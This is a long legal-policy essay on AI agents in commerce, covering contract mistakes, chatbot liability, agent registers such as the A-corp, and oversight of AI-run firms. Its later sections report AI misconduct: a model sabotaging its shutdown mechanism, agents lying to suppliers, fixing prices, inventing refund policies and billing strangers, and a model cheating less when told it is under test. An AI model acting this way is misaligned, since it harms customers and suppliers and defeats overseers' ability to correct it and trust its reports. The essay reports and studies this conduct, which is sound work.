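The majority decided that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had no right to cancel them. Both programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so the majority considered what the programmer knew. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from that. The court would also have counted anything he learned before the trades. It accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected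 happened.

Jonathan Mance dissented and would have reversed the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The answer was obvious, because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown".

Ana has one advantage over Quoine's customers, because her agent got the quantity wrong, which is a term of the contract, while the majority thought they had been mistaken about how the exchange would work. But she would still have to show that the supplier knew about the mistake. If a clerk at the supplier noticed that the order was ten times the usual size and kept quiet, Ana might succeed. If software accepted the order automatically, the majority's test would depend on what the person who wrote or ran the software knew, and that person probably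 never thought about Ana. A supplier could therefore be better off if no human looked at its orders, which is a bad incentive.

Mance's test avoids this problem and seems the better test for AI agents, but it might not help Ana. A price 250 times the market rate is almost certainly an error, while an order for ten times a shop's usual stock could be deliberate, for example before Christmas.

The majority's test is also hard to apply to a modern AI agent. Nobody programmed Ana's agent to order 10,000 chargers, and the developer of the underlying model has probably never heard of her shop. Delaware's draft tries to solve this problem by presuming what an agent knew and intended. Mance's test needs no such presumption, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have concluded from the facts.

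### What the software told the customer

Companies are also responsible for much of what their software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, and the tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

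Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers thought this implied that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for itself. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website. News reports often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is the tribunal's.

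Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. He did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, so the case is narrower than its reputation. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have a defence in a similar case. It is also unclear what reasonable reliance means when the customer is software too. If the supplier's chatbot had told Ana's agent that she could return unsold chargers, a court would have to decide whether the agent should have checked the supplier's full terms, which it could have read in a second.

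### When someone gets hurt

Now suppose that Ana's storeroom can hold only 2,000 chargers. While she is on holiday, the agent tells the courier to leave the remaining boxes in a shared hallway, and a neighbour falls over them and breaks a wrist.

If a human employee had given the courier that instruction, the neighbour could sue the company for the employee's carelessness. Under the rule of vicarious liability, employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully the employer chose and supervised them. It is less clear that the rule applies to software, which is not an employee and has no legal duty to be careful. The neighbour may instead have to prove that Ana or someone else at the company was careless in setting up or supervising the agent. Courts could close this gap by judging the agent's conduct as if a human employee had done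 the same thing.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail".

The rule is simple, but its effect may be modest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) says the committee knew of no defendant who had used the argument successfully. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet feared that the bill would also keep out relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault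 of other people.

The neighbour would still have to prove the case against Ana's company. The company could not argue that the agent did it, but it could blame the courier for leaving boxes where people walk. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's instruction, though that is close to arguing that the agent did it.

Defendants may not be able to rely for long on the argument that the harm was unforeseeable, though. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that liability usually requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, and that there are now published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions. Someone who deploys an agent without limits can therefore hardly claim that they could not have foreseen it doing the same.

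The neighbour might also sue the software's developer. Courts are only starting to consider what developers owe to strangers. On 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, California sued the company, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Blycha and colleagues also cite a 2024 ruling that let a claimant argue that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, was the employer's agent. The alleged agent in that case was the company rather than its software, and the company has money and can be sued.

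In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to give claimants more help. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, once a claimant had shown that the defendant was at fault, courts would also have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

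The new Product Liability Directive remains in place and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Blycha and colleagues note that a court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

If the accident happened in Europe, the directive could help the neighbour claim against the developer if a defect in the agent caused the fall. It would not help Ana recover the cost of the extra chargers, because it covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data but not a company's purely financial losses. Claims against the agent's user still depend mostly on each country's own rules. The withdrawn directive would have made such claims easier to prove, and its loss matters most to people with small injuries who cannot afford a technical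 expert.

Some lawyers would make whoever deploys an agent strictly liable for the harm it does. Blycha and colleagues consider this an open question and warn that the potential cost could deter companies from using agents unless they had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. Strict liability seems reasonable for the neighbour's wrist injury. Ana's company chose to use the agent and profits from it, and an ordinary insurer could cover the injury if its policy did not exclude AI.

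### What contracting capacity would add

The AI agent was not a party to the contract or a defendant in any of these cases. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, Hoppe (2026) sees a growing mismatch between what AI agents can do and their legal status. One response is to let agents make contracts in their own names.

This would add little for the order of 10,000 chargers. The supplier could sue the agent but recover only what the agent owned. If the agent had $10,000 and Ana's company had $60,000, the supplier would much rather have a claim against the company. If the company also remained liable, the supplier would need the agent as a second defendant only if the company could not pay or the order did not bind the company.

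The second of those possibilities is where capacity could help, because an agent with its own funds could compensate suppliers for orders it had no authority to make. But Ana's company could provide the same protection by buying insurance or posting a bond. That would be simpler than creating a new legal person, and the supplier could check the amount before shipping. (Some writers favour contract rights for AI systems for a different reason, as a route to peace between them and humans.)

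Chesterman suggests a more modest option for limited uses such as trading and logistics, in which the law would recognize AI systems as agents that act for humans but never in their own names. Delaware's draft does something similar for the AI managers of its new companies. This recognition would make it clearer that an AI agent can exceed its authority, and that a supplier who knows of the limit cannot enforce an order that exceeds it. An honest supplier might still not know the limit, but under present law a buyer can already disclose it by putting a purchase limit in the contract or the ordering system.

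Present rules work worst when there is no identifiable principal. Suppose an order came from an agent that pays from its own digital wallet, and whoever launched the agent has disappeared. The E-SIGN Act requires a person to whom the order is attributable, and the UNCITRAL rule requires a person who uses the system. Without such a person, the supplier cannot hold anyone to the contract. Registering a company for the agent to run would solve this because the company would be the party to the contract, and the agent would not need legal capacity of its own.

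If the agent had legal capacity, the supplier could also sue it, but by then the agent could have moved its money elsewhere. Suppliers can protect themselves fairly well by demanding payment in advance. The neighbour with the broken wrist had no chance to do that, and would need both a rule making whoever launched the agent liable for the harm it did and a way to find that person.

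## Finding out which agent acted

The neighbour who fell over the boxes of chargers can sue Ana's company because the boxes have its name on them. If an agent had sent them and nobody knew whose it was, the neighbour would have nobody to sue, however favourable the law on carelessness. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a summary of the A-corp proposal by its inventors on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, points out that the debate over who should pay for an agent's mistakes assumes we already know which agent made them.

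### What company registers reveal

Large businesses once posed a similar problem. Before 1844, someone with a claim against an English company that had no charter usually had to sue its members, who might number in the hundreds and change from week to week. Registration gave claimants a single defendant whose name stayed the same when its members changed. The Companies Act of 1862 required every registered British company to have an office where anyone could deliver legal papers. A limited company also had to paint its name outside each place of business and print it on its letters and bills. A director who signed a bill without the name could have to pay it himself. Any member of the public could read the list of shareholders for a shilling.

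Since a company answers for its employees' carelessness, a claimant also does not need to know which of them was to blame.

Finding a company's owner can be much harder. In Delaware, the certificate that creates an LLC has to include little more than the company's name and its registered agent, so the neighbour could sue Ana's LLC without learning that Ana owns it. An AIC's certificate would have to name its owner, but if that owner is an LLC, the LLC's own certificate doesn't have to name its owner, so the public record might not show which person is behind the AIC.

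Congress tried to fix this with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. From January 2024, most small companies had to give FinCEN the name, address, date of birth and identity document number of their beneficial owners. The Act defined beneficial owners much as the rules for banks do. Investigators could search the database, and banks could with a customer's consent, but the public could not.

Courts repeatedly suspended the duty, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they could leave out American owners. These exemptions still applied in January 2026, according to a note in *How to Count AIs*. Congress had not repealed the act, so the Treasury could restore the duty by changing its own rule. Until it does, an American investigator who wants to know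 who owns Ana's company will probably have to ask her bank.

Collecting names is also not enough if nobody checks them. Since 2016, Britain has published the names of the people who control its companies, but for years its registry accepted more or less whatever companies wrote. It began requiring directors and controllers to prove their identity only in November 2025.

### Why AI agents are hard to count

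In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source models to look for nearby connections. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source models no longer exist, and the agent that approved the connection identified itself as a version of the assistant that nobody recognizes.

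Even counting the agents that took part is difficult. An AI agent has no body, and a single conversation can run on chips in several countries. Copies start out identical but diverge as soon as they receive different instructions, and some exist for only a few seconds. The owner of a longer-lived agent may replace its model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original is left.

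People who work with these systems also use "an AI" to mean different things. Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, lists three: the trained model, one running copy of it, and a persona that several models share. None of these definitions identifies the other party when someone makes a deal with an AI. Variengien suggests treating a group of copies acting together as something like a human organization. The comparison is helpful, but most organizations can list their staff, while a group of copies may not have a list of its members.

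Experiments have not settled whether AI models act as if the survival of their copies matters to them. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when told to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models do act as if their copies' survival matters to them. That may be right, but the models may also just have responded to more dramatic wording.

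### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two facts that might matter legally. The first, thin identity, is the link between an agent's act and the human behind it, such as the one between the boxes in the hallway and Ana. A bank establishes something similar when it checks who its customers are. Once that link is known, a court can at least ask whether Ana was careless.

A person who uses an AI agent often cannot prevent it from doing harm. She would lose the benefit of having an agent if she reviewed every decision, and nobody can fully predict what goals a model will pursue after its training. Arbel and colleagues compare her to Walmart, which cannot prevent every crime by its employees, so the law also punishes the employee, who can prevent the crime by not committing it. Arbel and colleagues want the law to punish AI agents in the same way, by taking away money and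 other resources that the agents need.

This requires thick identity, which means knowing from agents' goals whether they are separate or count as one. Arbel and colleagues use identical twins to explain why. If a court always blames the same twin and the other does not care about her, the other can misbehave freely, so the court would need to tell them apart. But if the twins share every goal and do not mind which of them achieves it, punishing one leaves the other free to carry on, and the court would do better to treat them as one person. Two copies of Ana's agent could be like either pair of twins, and she might not know which.

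### The A-corp and its key

Arbel and colleagues think the law can avoid having to find out which agent acted by giving agents a company to run, which they call an A-corp. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owners would have to disclose who they are, and a sale of the company would take effect only once the parties had recorded it publicly, as with land.

Each A-corp would act by signing with a private digital key, and a national register would list the matching public key. Anyone could use the public key to check a signature but not to forge one. Web browsers already check billions of signatures a day in much the same way when they connect to secure sites.

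Suppose Ana turns her company into an A-corp and gives the private key to her main agent. The agent can then issue tokens, which are limited permissions, to other agents that work for it. The main agent gives a purchasing agent a token for orders of up to $5,000. An order for 1,000 chargers at $4 each goes through. The mistaken order for 10,000 would cost $40,000, so the supplier's software rejects it. The supplier would not have to guess what Ana had authorized, and the dispute in the last section would not arise.

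In return, the company would have to stand by anything that carried a valid signature. It could not argue that one of its agents had exceeded its role, because the law would not recognize that agent as a separate actor. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether, under present law, a credential that overstates an agent's authority would bind the person the agent works for, but it would bind an A-corp. This rule is hard on Ana if someone steals the key or tricks the agent into signing, but she can prevent either more easily than the supplier can.

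A valid signature proves that somebody used the company's key, but not which software used it, since software can copy a key as easily as it can copy itself. This hardly matters for thin identity, because the key still leads to Ana's company and then to Ana.

Accidents are harder, because a box in a hallway has no signature and the neighbour had no chance to ask for one. Arbel and colleagues accept that a voluntary system would fail here, and also where an agent lies about its identity or the people dealing with it prefer not to know. They would eventually require any AI agent that acts in public to work through an A-corp. Businesses would have to check the agent's credentials, and a business that didn't might share liability for the harm. The neighbour could then get the A-corp's number from the courier, who would have had to check it before taking the agent's instructions.

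### Would the key-holder keep order?

The most ambitious part of the proposal is its prediction that agents with money at stake will govern one another. Arbel and colleagues reason that an agent can do nothing without resources, above all computing power. If an A-corp holds those resources, the agent with the key will guard them by giving wide permissions only to agents that share its goals, and narrow ones to the rest. A-corps that misjudge which agents share their goals will waste their money and close, so the survivors will behave like single agents with consistent goals. Fines and damages will then influence them as they influence other companies.

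Agents need computing power, but they may not need it for long. If Ana tells her agent to maximize December's profit, a court judgment two years later over boxes left in a hallway won't stop it from achieving that goal. A legal penalty can influence an agent only if the agent's goal lasts long enough for the penalty to interfere with it.

The A-corp must also be the agent's only practical source of computing power. An agent that can use its owner's personal account, or pay a careless supplier in cryptocurrency, has less to lose when a court empties the A-corp's account. Compulsory registration would help if sellers of computing power checked their customers.

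An A-corp's profits also don't necessarily benefit the agent that runs it. If the company makes $50,000 and Ana takes it all as a dividend, the agent has no more to spend than before. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner might do this, and suggest that owners might let successful agents spend some of the company's money on the agents' own goals. Ana would probably find this strange, since she bought her agent to sell chargers.

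The key-holder then has to judge which agents to trust. Arbel and colleagues give the example of two copies of a model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The first cannot easily tell whether the second will help or try to redirect the trip, so it starts by letting the second do only minor tasks. This is sensible, and the key-holder can do it without knowing what the other agent intends. However, judging other agents is about as hard for the key-holder as judging the key-holder is for Ana. Speed and constant monitoring reduce the difficulty but do not remove it.

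An A-corp whose key-holders judge badly can survive the competition that is supposed to eliminate it, if its agent misuses only part of its resources. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an agent that can divert some of its firm's computing capacity to raise a proxy score, a measure that differs from what the business needs. The agent never diverts all of the capacity, because the business cannot produce anything without AI. But it diverts some unless the harm to the business from the first unit diverted would lower the agent's own payoff by at least as much as the higher score would raise it. The firm may therefore stay open with a misaligned agent in charge, while the damage spreads to other firms through shared systems. Competition also does not eliminate a company that makes money by harming strangers who never identify it.

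Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the expected legal penalties change. This is some evidence that models respond to penalties, but the simulated models learn the penalties from their instructions, and a real agent would have to estimate its chances of getting caught.

The prediction seems most plausible for an agent that runs one company for years, keeps much of what the company earns and cannot buy computing power any other way. Ana's agent meets only the first condition, and only if she does not replace the agent. The register and the spending limits would be useful even if the prediction is wrong, because they depend on how Ana responds to the law rather than how the agent does.

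### Paying people to register

Arbel and colleagues expect to need compulsion, but Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, hopes to attract people with benefits. Werbach's framework has three grades of registration for AI agents:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration gives it a defined legal structure and offers legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive to take part.
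- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is a guaranteed sum for paying claims, and a contract that both people and software can read, which sets out how to resolve disputes.

If Ana's agent had full registration with a $50,000 bond, the neighbour could collect $20,000 for the broken wrist even if Ana's company had no money. Courts could still hold owners personally liable if they abused their protection. Werbach also expects the register to provide insurers with the information to price cover for agents, which would give users another reason to join.

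This bargain is weak because Ana can already get limited liability by forming an ordinary LLC. A legislature could make it more attractive by withdrawing ordinary limited liability for harm done by unregistered agents. That would be a reasonable trade, but it would bring back some of the compulsion that Werbach hopes to avoid.

Werbach would build the register on a blockchain, while Arbel and colleagues consider blockchains a poor fit because their designers meant them to work anonymously and without a government. A blockchain makes a record hard to alter, but it doesn't stop people from entering false names, which was the problem in Britain.

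### Companies that outlast enforcement

Both proposals assume that the law can act against a company once it has identified it. In *The Rights Monster*, published on 2 December 2026, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, dispute this for what they call machine corporations. They argue that allowing such companies would be a step towards AI rights that leave humans with less and less control.

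Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that an AI running a company "inherits" all of the company's rights. Strictly speaking, the rights still belong to the company, as they do under a human chief executive. But whoever runs a company decides how to use its rights, so the practical difference may be small.

The argument about enforcement depends on companies being able to copy themselves. According to *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), the paper describes a large group of machine corporations registered in a permissive country and doing business elsewhere. When a regulator acts against one of them, the group goes to court, moves whatever assets it can to its other members and forms new companies. This resembles a Sybil attack in computer security, in which one person operates many false identities, except that each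 identity here would be a real company with the right to sue.

People already do this with shell companies, and courts have some remedies, such as reversing transfers and treating a group of companies as one business, but these take time. If it takes six months to close a company and a day to register another, a regulator who pursues them one by one will never finish.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that agents would create A-corps in such numbers, since each would need registration and capital and would complicate the business. They note that AT&T has not formed millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This is not very reassuring, because AT&T wants its customers to find it, and a company trying to avoid a court judgment may need only a few replacement companies.

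The regulator would do better to act against something the group cannot copy, such as its human owner or bank account. Hoel and Aguirre's argument is therefore strongest against companies without owners. It is weaker against an A-corp or a Delaware AIC if the ownership records are accurate, because each must have an owner on record.

### One accountable human

Hoel and Aguirre want every company that is formed or does business in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who actually controls it and is responsible for what it does. They also propose a national register that gives each AI agent an identifier, like a licence plate, that can be traced to a human supervisor.

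The licence plate is a good model because it identifies a car's owner, not its driver, and that is usually enough to start an investigation. Similarly, all the copies that Ana sets to work could share her company's number, and the company could keep its own records of which copy did what. Giving a separate number to each of 17 copies that exist for a few seconds would fill the register with useless entries.

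Argentina's bill may already come close to the rule about humans. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an automated company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter (a person who sets the company up) with unlimited liability. A claimant could then pursue the promoter if the company ran out of money, which President Milei did not suggest when he described the bill. The inventors of the A-corp still call the bill's compulsory label "not a leash", because the bill does not provide for keys, a register of agents or disclosure of beneficial owners. They are right that a victim who cannot connect an agent to a company gains little from a rule that the company must pay. But a named promoter with unlimited liability would be a stronger safeguard than anything the A-corp proposal requires of an A-corp's owners.

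According to Markovic, one of two questions Hoel and Aguirre leave open is how far a country can restrict companies formed elsewhere. A country can refuse to let them register or open bank accounts. Hoel and Aguirre suggest using the international standards against money laundering to cut machine corporations off from banks. Like other controls that rely on banks, this would do little against a company that can operate with cryptocurrency alone.

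The other is how to stop people from taking money to serve as the accountable human. This has happened with ordinary companies. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 people, sold their services as directors of companies they knew almost nothing about. A British court disqualified one resident, who had directed more than 1,300 companies, from managing any company.

A legislature could limit how many AI-run companies one person may answer for, and a register would make it easy to see who had exceeded the limit. The legislature could also define control by what the person can do. Ana can switch off her agent, read its accounts and block a payment. A paid stand-in who could do none of these things would fail the test, but an owner who expected nobody to check would still have a reason to pay one.

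An owner could also get around a limit on companies per person by paying a thousand people to answer for one company each. Every entry in the company register would look normal. To find the connection, investigators would need to know that the same agent ran all thousand companies, so the register would have to list each company's agent as well as the person who answers for it.

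## Supervising the manager: directors, auditors and records

A register can show that Ana answers for her company, but she still has to find out what her agent is doing with its money. Owners have had the same problem with human managers for centuries. In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that nobody could expect company directors, who manage "other people's money", to watch over it as carefully as partners watch their own. Economists call this the agency problem. The manager knows more about the business than the owner does, and the owner bears most of the losses.

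### Checks that came out of scandals

The Charitable Corporation lent money to London's poor against pawned goods, until insiders drained its funds through loans against goods that did not exist. In 1742 an English court held its committee members liable, including some whose only fault was inattention. Directors' duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and supervise the business, goes back to cases like this. Their duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests before the company's. In 1854 the House of Lords let a Scottish railway get out of a contract for ironwork because one of its directors was also a partner in the supplier. The judges refused to consider whether the price was fair, since a court can seldom tell how hard a director bargained for his company when he also had a stake in the other side.

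Britain made company audits compulsory again in 1900, after a run of frauds. The worst was by Jabez Balfour, a member of Parliament whose group of property companies collapsed in 1892 and ruined thousands of small savers. The auditor of the group's bank had warned the directors that its loans were badly secured but had told the shareholders almost nothing. In 1895 the Court of Appeal held him liable for a dividend that the bank could not afford. A year later the same court excused the auditors of a cotton mill whose manager had overstated its stock for years. One judge called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and the court reasoned that auditors may trust an apparently honest manager's figures.

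The United States had no federal rules on company accounts until after the crash of 1929. The Swedish financier Ivar Kreuger sold Americans large amounts of stocks and bonds without letting any one auditor see all of his companies' books. After his death in 1932, accountants found forged Italian government bonds among the assets. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold securities to the public to publish audited accounts, and an act of 1934 required regular reports afterwards. The 1934 act also let the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulate how managers ask for shareholders' votes, because scattered shareholders had been signing their votes over to managers who told them very little.

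The energy company Enron had audited accounts and a distinguished board when it collapsed in December 2001. It had hidden debts in partnerships run by its finance chief. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, had warned the chairman in August, and a lawyer then advised Enron that Texas law did not protect whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made chief executives certify the accounts personally, and let employees of public companies sue if their employer punished them for reporting fraud.

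Most of this American law applies only to companies with publicly traded securities. Ana's LLC does not have to publish accounts or hire an auditor, and Delaware lets an LLC's operating agreement remove its manager's duties of care and loyalty. So a typical AI-run company would start with few of these checks, just as a typical small company run by a person does.

### Why a director must be human

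Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, so shareholders always elect individuals, who must vote in person and can be made to explain themselves in court. The state's LLC and partnership statutes let any "person" manage the business, including another company. In practice that company also acts through people, so the difference mattered little until recently.

In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2025) argues that once AI has self-awareness, agency and general intelligence, it could create more value as a manager than as property, and that the law could make it a legal person so that it could manage. A firm that uses AI today owns it, either as a tool or as what Rhee calls an "android serf" that replaces human labour. Firms other than corporations can already have legal persons as managers, so the law would need little change to let AI run them. Rhee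 would not let AI serve as corporate directors or officers, because corporations are more consequential and could do more damage. Rhee's 2024 draft of the article lists further conditions: federal registration and reporting, capital requirements in return for limited liability, and rules for removing AI managers.

The compromise relies on legal form, which is a poor guide to how much damage a business can do. Some of the world's largest hedge funds are LLCs or partnerships. Owners can also waive the manager's duties in these forms, so Rhee would admit AI managers where the law requires least of managers. Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* sets a stricter test, calling an AI manager a "nonstarter" if it cannot fulfil a manager's core legal duty. That test suits LLCs as well as corporations. A limit based on a firm's size or line of business would address Rhee's worry better.

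Others think the rule is wrong for corporations too. Daeenabi's *Beyond Human Oversight* (2025) argues that the usual justifications for it fail and that corporations should be free to design their own boards. Resnick's *The Independence Illusion* (2026) discusses a proposal to appoint AI systems as independent directors, and argues that human boards were never really independent either. But one AI director alongside eight people is a much smaller step than an AI manager working alone, because the eight people can outvote it.

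### What agents did when they ran businesses

Early AI agents were unreliable at running shops. Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI models, built a simulated vending machine business called Vending-Bench. The Decoder reported that the models of the time sometimes outperformed humans and sometimes spiralled into conspiracy theories. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* says the agent, a Claude model, had notes, web search, a chat channel with its customers and an instruction to make a profit. It lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

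Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely stopped but the agent was still gullible. It was willing to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January, a type of contract that a 1958 federal law bans. It also offered an employee security work at $10 an hour, well under California's minimum wage. Human colleagues caught both mistakes.

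Later models stay on task for much longer. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and one simulated year to find suppliers, haggle, set prices and deal with complaints, while paying $2 a day for its location. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. A harder simulation, CEO-Bench, gives an agent $1 million and a fictional software company with no customers. The Decoder reports that only three models had more than $1 million after 500 days.

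Many of the agents that ran the simulated business successfully also cheated. Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a study by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung in which 20 models ran the business with no instructions about whether to follow rules. Agents denied refunds, invented company policies to avoid accepting returns and fixed prices with competitors. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games against other agents. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for.

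TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that a simulation does not prove a model would behave this way in a live business. Dishonesty seems to be one way to make money in these tests, but not a necessary one, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied.

Real customers have been much harder to win. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* and *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describe two tests with real money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the results of a third, and Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) gives the details.

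| Test | Set-up | Money | Errors and misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol ran a phone app business for 24 hours with $350 | No new revenue; $250.50 left | Lied and sent spam |
| Bottleneck Labs, September 2026 | Seven models had 72 hours and $300 each | No revenue; about $360 spent, plus $2,800 on computing | Qwen 3.8 billed strangers over $12,000 for work it had not done; Grok 4.5 spammed job seekers; one agent slept for over 40 hours |
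| Andon Labs, December 2026 | Three models ran five online businesses each for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business | $826 of sales; $2,742 lost, not counting computing | Gemini 4 Neon entered invented birth dates on forms; GPT-6.2 Astra turned away paying customers |

In the December test, Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, so it lost the least and came first. Few human businesses make a profit in their first three days either, so these tests are better evidence of conduct than of commercial ability.

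The longest real test is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for it, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarized a newspaper report that found the shop without customers and losing money fast. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, added that the staff were content. A Stockholm café that Andon Labs handed to another agent, Mona, had a more promising start, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), published after two weeks.

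Luna has also recommended dismissing a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that somebody had to remind Luna of the policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

### Duties and votes

The duty of loyalty mostly targets managers who enrich themselves or their relatives. An AI agent has no relatives to give contracts to, but it can waste the owner's money in other ways. Anthropic suspects that its AI shopkeeper gave so much away because developers train models to be helpful, which left it too eager to please customers. A rule against conflicts of interest would not prevent this, but it could cover an agent that buys services from its own developer. The strict approach of 1854 looks sensible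 in that case, and the owner should have to approve such purchases even when the price is fair.

The duty of care carries over better, because it can apply to the people above the agent. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board appeared to have no system for keeping itself informed about food safety. A board that let an agent run the business without arranging for reports on what might go wrong would be in much the same position.

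Soltes suggests that the simplest answer may be to hold managers responsible for what the software they oversee does, but observes that many of the savings disappear if a human must take part in every decision. The Blue Bell rule avoids much of that cost because it requires a working reporting system and a response to warnings. Ana would have to make sure that complaints about fires reached her, but she would not have to approve each order of chargers.

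Ana has more power than any voting shareholder because she can replace her agent this afternoon, but she may not want to. If her agent invented rival quotes to get cheaper chargers, as Opus 5.5 did, her accounts would still be accurate and her profits would be higher. Delaware law treats directors who knowingly break the law for profit as disloyal, but shareholders usually bring the claim. Votes, audits and published accounts developed mainly to protect investors from managers, and they do much less to protect a supplier whom the manager cheats on the investor's behalf.

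### Records that nobody can read

An agent's records can expose misconduct that a human manager would deny. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Andon Labs could prove this because the model had written out the plan in its reasoning, which is stronger evidence than most fraud investigators ever get. The firm counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

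They would also have to find it. In one year of Vending-Bench 2, a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens, or fragments of words, while running a single vending machine. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person working full time would need between eighteen months and two and a half years to read them. Ana could sample the records or search them for large payments, as auditors do with human firms, but the lie about the distributor was in one email among thousands of messages.

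The records also don't always contain the reasons for a decision. Soltes and Jung charged their agents for the computing they used, so thinking cost money. Some agents began rejecting most refund requests, often without reviewing them, which left hardly any reasoning for an auditor to find. Explanations can also be false. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged several of the model's answers, because the model's explanation of them was so plausible. But the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

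The same post, which its author calls very tentative, raises a harder problem, which is that a model may cheat less when it is told it is being tested. In one test environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The previous version cheated in 57% and 53% of runs, respectively. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts of a related model, Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal states linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. Such awareness need not appear in anything the model writes.

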